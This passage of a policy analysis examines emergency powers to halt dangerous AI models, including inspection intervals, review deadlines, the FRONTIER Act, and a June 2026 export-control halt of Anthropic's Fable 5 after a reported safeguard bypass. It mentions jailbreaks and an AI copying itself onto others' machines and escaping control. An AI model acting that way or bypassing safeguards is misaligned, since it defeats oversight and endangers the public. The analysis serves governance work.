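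Large developers must also send New York and Illinois summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer and the state agree on another schedule. At the pace of Anthropic's recent internal models, one or two stronger successors could appear between summaries. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting California's law into practice, recommends that the state ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents and prepare for recursive self-improvement. It favors starting with disclosure because rushed rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones leave the public exposed.

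The White House has so far relied on warnings. In October the task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system that gives the government early notice of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). The task force discussed no new rules at its first official meeting.

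### What nuclear inspectors do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with a similar timing problem for decades. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from civilian use to weapons, and they have to detect any diversion before the country can finish a bomb. The agency's published safeguards definitions use three quantities to describe this timing problem.

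A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material needed to make one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Conversion time is the time needed to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon. It is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The timeliness goal is how soon inspectors should be able to detect a diversion, and it roughly follows conversion time. The IAEA aims for one month for fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

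The one-month goal only loosely matches the conversion time, since a country with plutonium metal could finish converting it in 10 days. The rule therefore works partly by deterrence, because a government that starts converting its plutonium can't be sure of finishing before the next visit.

The same reasoning gives a formula for AI. Let *I* be the interval between inspections, *V* the time to test and judge what the inspectors find, *R* the time to issue and carry out a halt, and *W* the decision window. In the worst case, the danger arises just after the inspectors leave, so:

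*I* + *V* + *R* ≤ *W*

If *V* is 10 days, *R* is 2 days and *W* is four weeks, inspectors have to come at least every 16 days. With an eight-week window, they could come every 44 days. Quarterly summaries are too infrequent in both cases. If the verifier has no standing access and *V* is seven weeks, no inspection schedule can meet a four-week window.

The comparison with nuclear material fails when someone needs reliable numbers for the formula. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. The closest equivalent in AI is computing power, but the amount needed for a given capability falls as algorithms improve. If plutonium requirements fell at the rate implied by a sixfold yearly improvement in algorithms, the 8 kilograms would become 1.3 kilograms after a year. Nuclear accounting also detects theft by finding material missing from the inventory, which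 wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a model's weights because the original would still be there.

Conversion time is no more stable. The IAEA can use the same figures for decades because the chemistry of plutonium changes slowly, but the time from a dangerous AI skill to actual harm depends on who controls the model, how well its targets defend themselves, and how much other AI systems can help. The four-to-eight-week window comes from the gaps between three Anthropic models, and the next gap may be shorter. A regulator could not rely on a fixed table as the IAEA does, but a crisis clause could still use the agency's method if the regulator based the interval on the shortest recent gap between models and revised it with each new one.

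### Ways to shorten verification

Placing evaluators inside the companies would save the most time, because it would almost eliminate the reporting and access steps. The draft SAFE AI Act would have them test models before any deployment, including use within the company. In the ten-day case, they might see the network results on the same day the alarmed employee does.

Evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to see its problems as the company does, and they may hope to work there one day. Khan similarly argues that an institution that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party, which is usually the company. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, as would leaving the final judgement to people who do not work on site. The evaluators would presumably belong to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, so they would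 be independent of the company but not of the Commerce Secretary, who would hold the power to halt models. Having a court or a separate panel make the finding from the evidence they collect would address this too, but it would add a few days.

The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, the third of the federal bills, rely instead on independent verification organisations, which the FRONTIER Act would license. The Washington Examiner piece argues for private verifiers over a government laboratory because the necessary tests do not exist yet and someone has to invent them quickly. It describes verifiers who monitor risk continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. The continuous monitoring matters in an emergency, since a report every six months would miss the whole decision window.

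Private verifiers depend on the companies they check for their income, and a verifier with only five or six possible customers can't easily afford to lose one. Illinois has tried to limit this dependence in the yearly audits it will require from 2028. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the payment can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can switch to another the next year. A regulator that assigned auditors would remove that pressure. The Illinois audit also has a narrower purpose than emergency verification. It checks whether a company has complied with the law and its own safety framework, and a company can comply fully while its newest model becomes dangerous.

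Secrecy is a problem for any verifier, because companies have good reason to protect unreleased models and governments do not want a rival state to learn how those models work. Illinois gives auditors the unredacted documents but lets the company forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require them to read everything on its premises. These limits need not delay a finding much if both sides have agreed on them beforehand, but they make it harder to convince anyone else, as METR found with its redacted assessment of Anthropic. The verifier could show everything to a judge with the necessary clearance and publish only the conclusion. The public would then have to trust both the verifier and the court, which is still better than trusting the official alone.

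An analysis for the California State Assembly in July 2025 described a version of SB 53 that delayed annual audits until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The White House, by contrast, published deadlines on 3 December that gave six companies four weeks to hire auditors from the same small pool. The companies also have until the end of December to set up internal monitoring teams, and until 31 January to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls. An auditor hired in December may therefore have to wait a month for standards to audit against. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

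The deadline could still be useful, because an auditor with a signed contract and a security pass has completed the step that takes outsiders longest, even if the first audit is slow. The shortage of evaluators is also less severe than it looks, because few companies build the most capable models. Khan counts roughly five and suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Ten evaluators at each company would mean fifty people. According to LawAI, an earlier federal draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which is $2 million a year per evaluator if the agency spent it on nothing else. Hiring the evaluators would be harder than funding them, because the laboratories want the same people.

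Scher and colleagues' plan for monitoring chip use would require any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have continuing physical access at first, and would begin by determining whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips still need development, but they could later do some of this work with fewer visits, which would also ease companies' fears about their secrets.

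Such monitoring would help more with enforcing a halt than with proving an emergency. Inspectors could see within hours whether a company had stopped a large training run. They would learn less about the research loop, because an AI system that plans experiments and writes code is running an existing model, much like one that answers customers' questions. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to look at what the system was doing, which brings back the problem of secrecy. The plan's wider weakness is that better algorithms make small clusters more dangerous. Scher and colleagues accept that advances in AI would make their agreement less effective.

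Another way to save time is to require less proof for shorter orders. In the United States, for example, police need only reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, but a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The July version of the FRONTIER Act took the same approach to provisional orders. For a one-week halt, the standard might be a single independent repetition of the test that raised concern, which an on-site verifier could finish in two or three days. Any longer order would need a full finding.

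An official could abuse this by issuing one weakly supported order after another. The usual answer is to require stronger evidence for each weekly renewal. This works much better for orders that halt a company's activity than for orders that give officials new powers, because a company can restart its chips after a week, but nobody can undo a week of surveillance. If an AI is already escaping, even three days is too long to wait for verification, and the official has to act on the evidence available in the first few hours.

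## Provisional self-declaration with mandatory review

An official who has only hours to act can declare the emergency without waiting for anyone else to confirm it, and justify the decision afterwards. Similarly, US police can arrest a suspect without a warrant on their own judgement, but a judge normally has to decide within 48 hours whether they had probable cause.

### The parts of the design

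Anyone who drafts a crisis clause of this kind has to settle six things:

1. who may declare the emergency
2. what standard the declarer must meet
3. what the declarer may do at once
4. who reviews the declaration
5. when the review is due
6. what happens to the emergency action if the review never comes

The last of these, the default, matters most because it determines who gains from delay. Suppose the official in the ten-day case halts the system and a court has three weeks to review the order, but the court is busy, the company's records arrive late, and the deadline passes without a ruling. If the order lapses by default, the official loses the halt, and so has a strong reason to assemble the evidence and press for a hearing before the deadline. If it continues by default, the company has to do that work while its system sits idle. When the emergency action is surveillance or rule by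 decree, the work of challenging it falls on the whole public, many of whom will not know what the official has done to them.

A simple calculation seems to favour letting an unreviewed halt continue rather than lapse. Let *s* be the chance that no review arrives in time, *p* the probability that the emergency is real, *L* the loss if a necessary halt ends too soon, and *C* the loss if a needless one drags on. The expected loss is *spL* if unreviewed halts lapse and *s*(1 − *p*)*C* if they continue. If *p* is 10%, *s* is 20% and *L* is 50 times *C*, these losses are *C* and 0.18*C* respectively.

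But this treats *s* as fixed, and officials can change it. Under lapse, an official with good evidence will make sure the review happens. If that cuts *s* to 2%, the cost of lapse falls to 0.1*C*. Under continuation, an official with a weak case will try to prevent the review, and if every such official succeeds, the cost of continuation rises to 0.9*C*. These figures are illustrative, but the ranking can reverse once officials respond to the default.

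A halt that lapses by default instead gives the company a motive to stall the review. A drafter can counter this by not counting any day on which the company withholds records the reviewer has requested. The deadline also has to be longer than the verification time, or justified halts will end before anyone can prove they were needed. Evaluators already inside a company may need up to 19 days, so a deadline of about three weeks would suit them. Outside evaluators may need two to six months, and it is hard to call a halt that long provisional.

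### The FRONTIER Act as a timeline

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the July version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers emergency orders. Suppose the Secretary of Commerce serves a provisional order on 1 March, and the company waits until the last moment to ask for a hearing.

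| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The order takes effect when the company receives it |
| 4 March | 3 | Deadline for sending the order to Congress |
| 11 March | 10 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 10 April | 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide on that request |
| 15 April | 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
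| 14 July | 135 | A final order issued on 15 April lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent to start the clock. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has published relevant methods, and can therefore avoid the requirement by not publishing any.

The order may cover only some uses or users, or apply only while a named safeguard is missing. It must state the conditions under which the Secretary will lift it. It extends to modified versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, to later models trained largely on the model's outputs. Without that rule, a company could retrain the model slightly and claim that the order no longer applied.

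A Secretary who stalls loses the halt, as the argument for lapse requires. If the company asks for a hearing and the Secretary never decides, the provisional order still lapses on day 45, and no final order can follow without that decision. If the company asks on the first day, the Secretary must decide by day 30, and the order then ends within a week unless the Secretary makes it final.

Each renewal of a final order needs a new written finding based on the facts at that time, but there is no limit on the number of renewals. The company can apply at any time to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days, although the Secretary may summarily reject a second application that offers nothing new.

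The 45 days are enough for evaluators who start inside the company but not for outsiders. The largest developers would have a verifier with access to unredacted records "at any time", according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Smaller frontier developers would have none, so the Secretary might have to decide on a final order against one before anyone had finished testing its model.

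### Who reviews the Secretary

The deadlines are strict, but the review is weak. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define, supports the order. The Secretary also holds the hearing and decides its outcome, or may appoint a hearing officer to conduct it. After-the-fact review is supposed to come from someone other than the declarer, but the bill does not guarantee that for the first 45 days.

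Congress gets a copy of the order within three days, but the bill gives it no vote on whether the order should stand. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one exists, unless the company claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority violates the Constitution. Once the order is final, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge then decides whether the order was "arbitrary" or unlawful, a much easier test for the government than proving that the emergency was real.

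If the company sued on 15 April, the judge would have to set a timetable by 25 April, almost eight weeks after the halt began. The bill requires the court to expedite the case but sets no deadline for a ruling, and the order stays in force in the meantime unless the judge suspends it.

This leaves the weakest orders with the least scrutiny. A Secretary who expects to lose in court can let a provisional order lapse on day 45, and no judge will examine the evidence for it. The public may never hear about it, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. At the pace of Anthropic's recent internal models, 45 days could set a developer back roughly one model generation.

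The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". Suppose a defence agency runs a frontier model for cyber operations and begins to lose control of it. If the agency has acted lawfully, the Secretary has no emergency power over it. The president can order the agency to stop without emergency powers, so the exclusion matters mainly when the president does not want it to stop.

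The Secretary may not issue a second provisional order against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different, which prevents a chain of 45-day orders based on one disputed test. During a fast takeoff, however, the facts change every week. A new test result might count as a material difference, and the Secretary would be the first to judge whether it did.

The other is the exclusivity clause, which makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed outside section 8 would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. Such a clause addresses a real complaint. In the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators objected that the government could restrict American models without notice and under unpublished requirements,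 as it did when it suspended two Anthropic models in June.

A company might use the same clause to challenge an improper repeat order by arguing that the Secretary had not followed section 8. The ban on early court review conflicts with this use of the clause, so a judge would first have to decide which provision prevails. The clause also applies only to actions that rest at least substantially on the danger of catastrophe, so an official who cites trade law or espionage instead may be able to avoid section 8.

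### How the rival proposals differ

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, would bring in a court much sooner. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an order from one of a few senior officials named in the statute takes effect at once and lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The order stays in force while the court considers the request, but lapses if the court doesn't rule within a fixed period. To win an extension, the government needs substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

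That makes the reviewer independent, and the halt still lapses by default at both stages. ARI does not say how long the court would have. Three days is about long enough for an on-site verifier to repeat one worrying test, and the result might justify asking for an extension, but a full finding could take almost three weeks. A court with only a week would often have to rule on little evidence or let the halt end.

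ARI also wants developers' safety frameworks to set conditions for stopping work. If someone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should halt, and the halt continues by default until the dispute is over. A regulator could therefore avoid the 72-hour clock by disputing a safeguard instead of declaring an emergency.

The draft SAFE AI Act gives the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, as the FRONTIER Act does. In their announcement, Rep. Sara Jacobs and the other sponsors promise "due process" but name neither a reviewer nor a deadline. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from the AI risk management trade publication Bureau of AI, points out that neither the draft's "serious and immediate danger" nor California's "emergency" describes anything measurable.

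Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a licensing regime that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under licensing, a model stays unreleased by default while the regulator decides, even before an emergency begins, whereas OpenAI's June proposal would let the release go ahead. But a licence to release would not help in the ten-day case, where the company uses the system only for its own research.

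The revised FRONTIER Act would give a reviewer better evidence. Bureau of AI lists civil penalties for near misses, wider incident reporting that covers deception by models, and guaranteed access for verifiers working inside the companies. None of the listed changes would remove the emergency hearing from the Secretary's control. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, so the bill has lost its Republican sponsor for now.

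California has yet to write most of these parts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The legislature would then have to settle who reviews a shutdown and what happens if nobody does. The recommendations pair the shutdown power with verified containment protocols, which matters because a shutdown order achieves little if the company has never tested how to carry it out. They would also let the state cap AI systems' work on designing their own successors, and a cap set in advance would leave less to decide in an emergency.

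The exclusivity clause in the July FRONTIER Act binds only federal officials, and none of the three current federal proposals would override stronger state laws. The country could therefore have two people who can each declare an AI emergency. If each has a 70% chance of noticing a real emergency and they judge independently, at least one will notice it 91% of the time. But if each raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no emergency, at least one will do so in almost 10% of them. For short halts, the better detection may justify the extra false alarms.

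Consulting more officials is a weaker safeguard. According to Rep. Ted Lieu, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence. Those two officials may know things that Homeland Security does not, but they answer to the same president.

### Self-defence and the veto

International law has used this design since 1945. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter lets a state defend itself against an armed attack without prior approval, but the state must immediately report its actions to the Security Council. Its right to act alone lasts until the Council "has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security".

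The fighting may therefore continue unless the Council acts. Acting requires nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, and a permanent member can veto a resolution about its own war. Russia cited Article 51 when it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day, eleven members voted for a resolution deploring the invasion, and Russia vetoed it. A week later, 141 states condemned the invasion in the General Assembly, which has no power to order a state to stop.

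Making the right to self-defence lapse by default would not have solved the problem. If the right had ended after 30 days without the Security Council's approval, Russia could have vetoed approval for Ukraine, which would then have lost its legal right to fight back. Automatic lapse protects people from a false declaration only when neither side can block the review. An AI treaty that let the leading AI powers veto reviews of one another would fail in the same way, whether or not declarations lapsed by default.

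The duty to report still has some value, because it creates a record while the facts are fresh. In 1986, more than two years after the case began, the International Court of Justice rejected the United States' claim that it had acted against Nicaragua in defence of other states, and counted the failure to report to the Security Council against that claim.

### South Korea, December 2024

In South Korea, the review took less than three hours. At about 10:30 on the evening of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. A military decree banned political activity, including the work of the National Assembly. The constitution lets the president declare martial law without the Assembly's approval but requires him to lift it if a majority of all members votes to end it. At about one in the morning, 190 of the 300 members met and voted unanimously to do so. Yoon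 agreed to lift it about three and a half hours later.

The Assembly could not use its power to end martial law unless its members got into the building. Police had closed the gates, so many members, including the speaker, climbed over the fence. Soldiers broke in through windows while staff piled furniture against the doors.

The voting rule was also clear. Ending martial law took 151 votes, and the members did not have to prove that Yoon's reasons were false. A rule requiring them to find that no emergency existed would have invited an argument about evidence, which Yoon could have prolonged.

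Finally, the soldiers hesitated. Their first helicopters landed at the Assembly more than an hour after the declaration, and commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag members out. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, found that the Assembly had been able to vote because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

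The vote was unanimous, but if soldiers had kept out 40 of those 190 members, it would have fallen one short and martial law would have continued. If the constitution had instead ended martial law after 24 hours unless the Assembly approved it, Yoon would have gained nothing by blocking the doors, because he would have needed the members inside to approve it.

### If AI systems carried out the orders

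The voting rule would survive automation best. An AI system that enforced martial law could check a signed record of the vote and stand down as soon as it counted 151 names, perhaps more reliably than a general would. But this works only if the president cannot change the system's instructions, so the constitution would have to name, before the crisis, someone else to control them.

Members' access would be harder to protect. The Assembly's members found gaps in a police line, but a government could use drones and cameras to watch the whole fence. Members could vote online instead, though the government might control the network.

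An automated force would hesitate only if its developers had trained it to. A soldier can doubt an order, stall, or ask for it in writing, and a president who wants to seize a parliament needs hundreds of people to obey on the same night. Developers could train AI systems to refuse plainly unlawful orders, but a government that controlled the training could remove that refusal in advance. Because copies of a model tend to respond alike, it would have to succeed only once. An automated force could also arrive sooner, so the Assembly might not have the hour it used before the first helicopters landed.

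Hesitation can also do harm when the order is to halt a dangerous AI system. Engineers who distrust the Secretary's evidence may shut the system down slowly or leave part of it running. Under the July FRONTIER Act, anyone bound by an order who violates it would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison. Such severe penalties are easier to defend when a reviewer can quickly correct a bad order than when the official who issued the order also decides the appeal.

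### When nobody can undo the action

The main objection to acting first is that a later review cannot undo permanent damage. A court can rule that an official should not have deleted a model, but it cannot restore the model. The obvious reply is to limit provisional powers to actions that a reviewer can reverse.

| Emergency action | Can a reviewer reverse it? | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a training run | Yes, from a saved copy | Time |
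| Suspending internal use or blocking a release | Yes | Time, revenue and perhaps a lead over rivals |
| Recalling a model already in use | Mostly | The losses of customers who relied on it |
| Deleting a model's weights | Only if a copy survives | Possibly the model |
| Copying the weights for the government | Not reliably | The company's exclusive control |
| Reading private messages | No | Privacy |

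The U.S. House of Representatives text does well by this measure. It lets the Secretary suspend or restrict work on a model but does not mention deleting or seizing the model or monitoring the public. ARI would go slightly further by letting the government recall a deployed model. For a short halt, the limit on the Secretary's immediate powers probably protects people more than the hearing does.

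But even a pause is not fully reversible. A rival may overtake a company that loses 45 days. The senators' letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand) warned that customers may stop building American models into critical work if the government can withdraw those models without notice, and that developers may move money away from frontier research. These effects could long outlast the order. Compensation of the kind Ackerman proposes for detainees could cover wasted computing time and lost sales, but nobody could reliably price a lost lead.

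Reversible actions may not be enough. If a model has copied itself onto other people's machines, suspending its developer's work will not stop the copies. The official may need to wipe those machines or disconnect a network that hospitals use. The official could make wiping less final by first saving an encrypted copy of each machine and giving a court the key, but this takes time, and thieves may try to steal a stored copy of a dangerous model.

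For irreversible actions, a drafter could require one quick approval from outside the government department that wants to act. Federal judges in the United States can already approve search warrants by telephone, and a judge on call could approve these actions the same way in perhaps an hour. The official would have to explain the evidence to someone with no stake in the decision, although this would not be independent verification, because the judge would hear only one side and test nothing. If the delay would be fatal, the clause could let the official skip the call and explain later why there was no time. The July FRONTIER Act already takes this approach to notifying a company.

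The other reply to the objection is to punish false declarations. Under the July FRONTIER Act as it stands, a company that ignores a sound order faces fines and its staff could go to prison, but the bill has no penalty for a Secretary who knowingly issues a baseless order.

A penalty deters a dishonest official only if *dF* > *B*, where *d* is the chance that a review exposes the lie, *F* is the size of the penalty and *B* is what the official gains from lying. If the official also runs the review, *d* is close to zero and even a very large penalty will not work. An independent reviewer therefore has to be in place before penalties can deter lying.

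The penalty must also spare honest mistakes. The stakes may justify ordering a halt at a 2% probability of an emergency, but an official who does so will nearly always turn out to be wrong. If each mistake could end the official's career, the official would wait for near certainty, which this design is meant to avoid. The penalty should therefore apply only to lying about the evidence or hiding it.

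Proving such an offence requires a record. Section 8 requires the Secretary to show the company all the information "on which the Secretary relied". It doesn't mention information that the Secretary saw and ignored, such as a second test that the system failed. A drafter who wanted to catch dishonest declarations would require the Secretary to show that information too.

A milder sanction would avoid the need to prove dishonesty. If a reviewer found that an order had no reasonable basis, the official could lose the power to issue orders without prior approval for a year. This would slow the response to a real emergency during that time, but a deputy or a second agency could hold the power instead to reduce the delay.

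Any penalty depends on someone being free to impose it. Prosecutors were able to charge Yoon with insurrection only because martial law had failed. If it had succeeded, he might have chosen the prosecutors. A Secretary of Commerce who wrongly halts an AI model gains no control over courts or prosecutors and can expect to be held accountable later. An official who has taken over surveillance or rules by decree may expect to escape punishment.

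## A test case: the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The United States tried a rough version of this design in June 2026. The Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, had no crisis clause to invoke, so he restricted two new Anthropic models with a letter under export-control law. The company shut them down within hours. The two sides then took 18 days to settle the matter, and no independent reviewer decided whether there had been an emergency.

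### The order and its end

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

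Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told the company. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help check the report. The NSA replied that users could get around the safeguards, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

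On Friday, 12 June, officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at the company who described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time in which officials set a 90-minute deadline but gave no details of the threat. Both models were still online when the deadline passed. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

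The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published in a blog post the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The first failure came at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived and about seven and a half hours after the informal deadline.

Talks at the Commerce Department on 15 June ended with the controls still in place. On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day.

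### An "is informed" letter

Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it a private letter. The requirement takes effect immediately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department does not first have to publish a draft rule and consider public comments. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the June 2026 letter unprecedented.

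The government's legal case has three steps:

1. An AI model is a technology that export law can control.
2. Letting someone use the model over the internet releases that technology to them.
3. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, even inside the United States.

The second step is the weakest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

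The government could reply that access may give away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory could train an imitation of the model on its answers. Rozenshtein adds that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled information. He considered the legal framework at least plausible, but he wrote before the text of the letter became public.

Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the order applied to every foreign national. His letter included no evidence and no end date, and the licence requirement would last "until further notice", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The public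 could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it four days later.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". By this account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and when Anthropic refused, they reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

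Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. Some weeks earlier they had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut it off when asked, according to a source close to the company. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to fears that a Chinese organisation had already used Mythos. These fears might explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, although Amazon's report was about Fable 5.

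Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software flaws, all already known. Other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. On the day of the order, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything, and one told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

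Both sides accept that the bypass worked, but they disagree about how much harm the halt could prevent. Anthropic has the stronger case on the findings in Amazon's report. It later reported that every model it tried, including several older ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious result. If so, a foreign intelligence service could still get everything in that report from other models after Fable 5 went offline.

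The government's better argument is that a limited bypass of the safeguards was a reason to worry about a broader one that nobody had found yet. Anthropic rates the underlying model above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and expects that someone will eventually discover a general bypass of the industry's safeguards. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless (2026) presents the case for stopping access first and settling the technical merits later. But the same worry has applied to Fable 5 since its return, because the new safeguards target the reported technique and cannot rule out others. This worry can justify a pause to repair a known fault, but it provides no clear point at which the pause should end.

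### What the testing centre found

Researchers from CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested both the original and improved safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". There may never be a public report to compare this with, since officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier that month to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

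CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, so its praise for the original safeguards is awkward for the Secretary and therefore more credible. But by late June the department was preparing to let the model return and had its own reasons to call it safe. Even strong safeguards can have a serious gap, so the finding does not settle whether the halt was justified.

Before the order, the NSA, which is outside the Commerce Department, took at most about a day to check the bypass. That was fast, but the NSA was not neutral. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the agency had been pushing for emergency export controls on Anthropic's models even before Fable 5 came out. The NSA also checked only whether the bypass worked, which is easier to establish than whether it gave attackers anything new.

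In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call. When asked whether the bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. S&P Global (2026) reports that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not review this order, and that Kessler said the law did not require them to.

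### How the order compares with the design

The table applies the six parts of a provisional self-declaration to the June order. The right-hand column describes a statute that requires a written basis, a hearing before someone else, and an expiry date.

| Part | June 2026 order | Statute with the missing parts |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Secretary of Commerce | Could be the same |
| Standard | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, with no facts given | A defined danger and written findings |
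| Immediate action | Licence needed for all foreign nationals, which shut both models down for everyone | A halt limited to the model or use in question |
| Reviewer | None; the Secretary reconsidered the order | Someone other than the Secretary |
| Deadline for review | None | A fixed date |
| If no review comes | The order continues | The order lapses |

The government issued a legally binding order about a day after Amazon's warning, and a willing company complied less than five hours later. A new statute would do little to speed this up.

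The 18 days are harder to interpret. They fall near the top of the 4 to 19 days that evaluators already inside a company might need, but testing took up only part of them. Anthropic also had to negotiate and to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. The testers had earlier work to build on, because government and private teams had spent weeks trying to break Fable's safeguards before its release.

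Negotiators also don't have to decide whether the danger was real, as a reviewer would. They only have to find terms that both sides prefer to a longer dispute. Anthropic was under pressure to settle because its best models were offline and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, after investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. The government was under less pressure, though a long ban could have shaken confidence in the US AI industry. The settlement is therefore poor evidence that either side was right about the bypass.

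Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments from Anthropic that Lutnick relied on in the letter ending the controls. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also announced that it would give the government computing power for testing and earlier access to some new models. It said the new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests.

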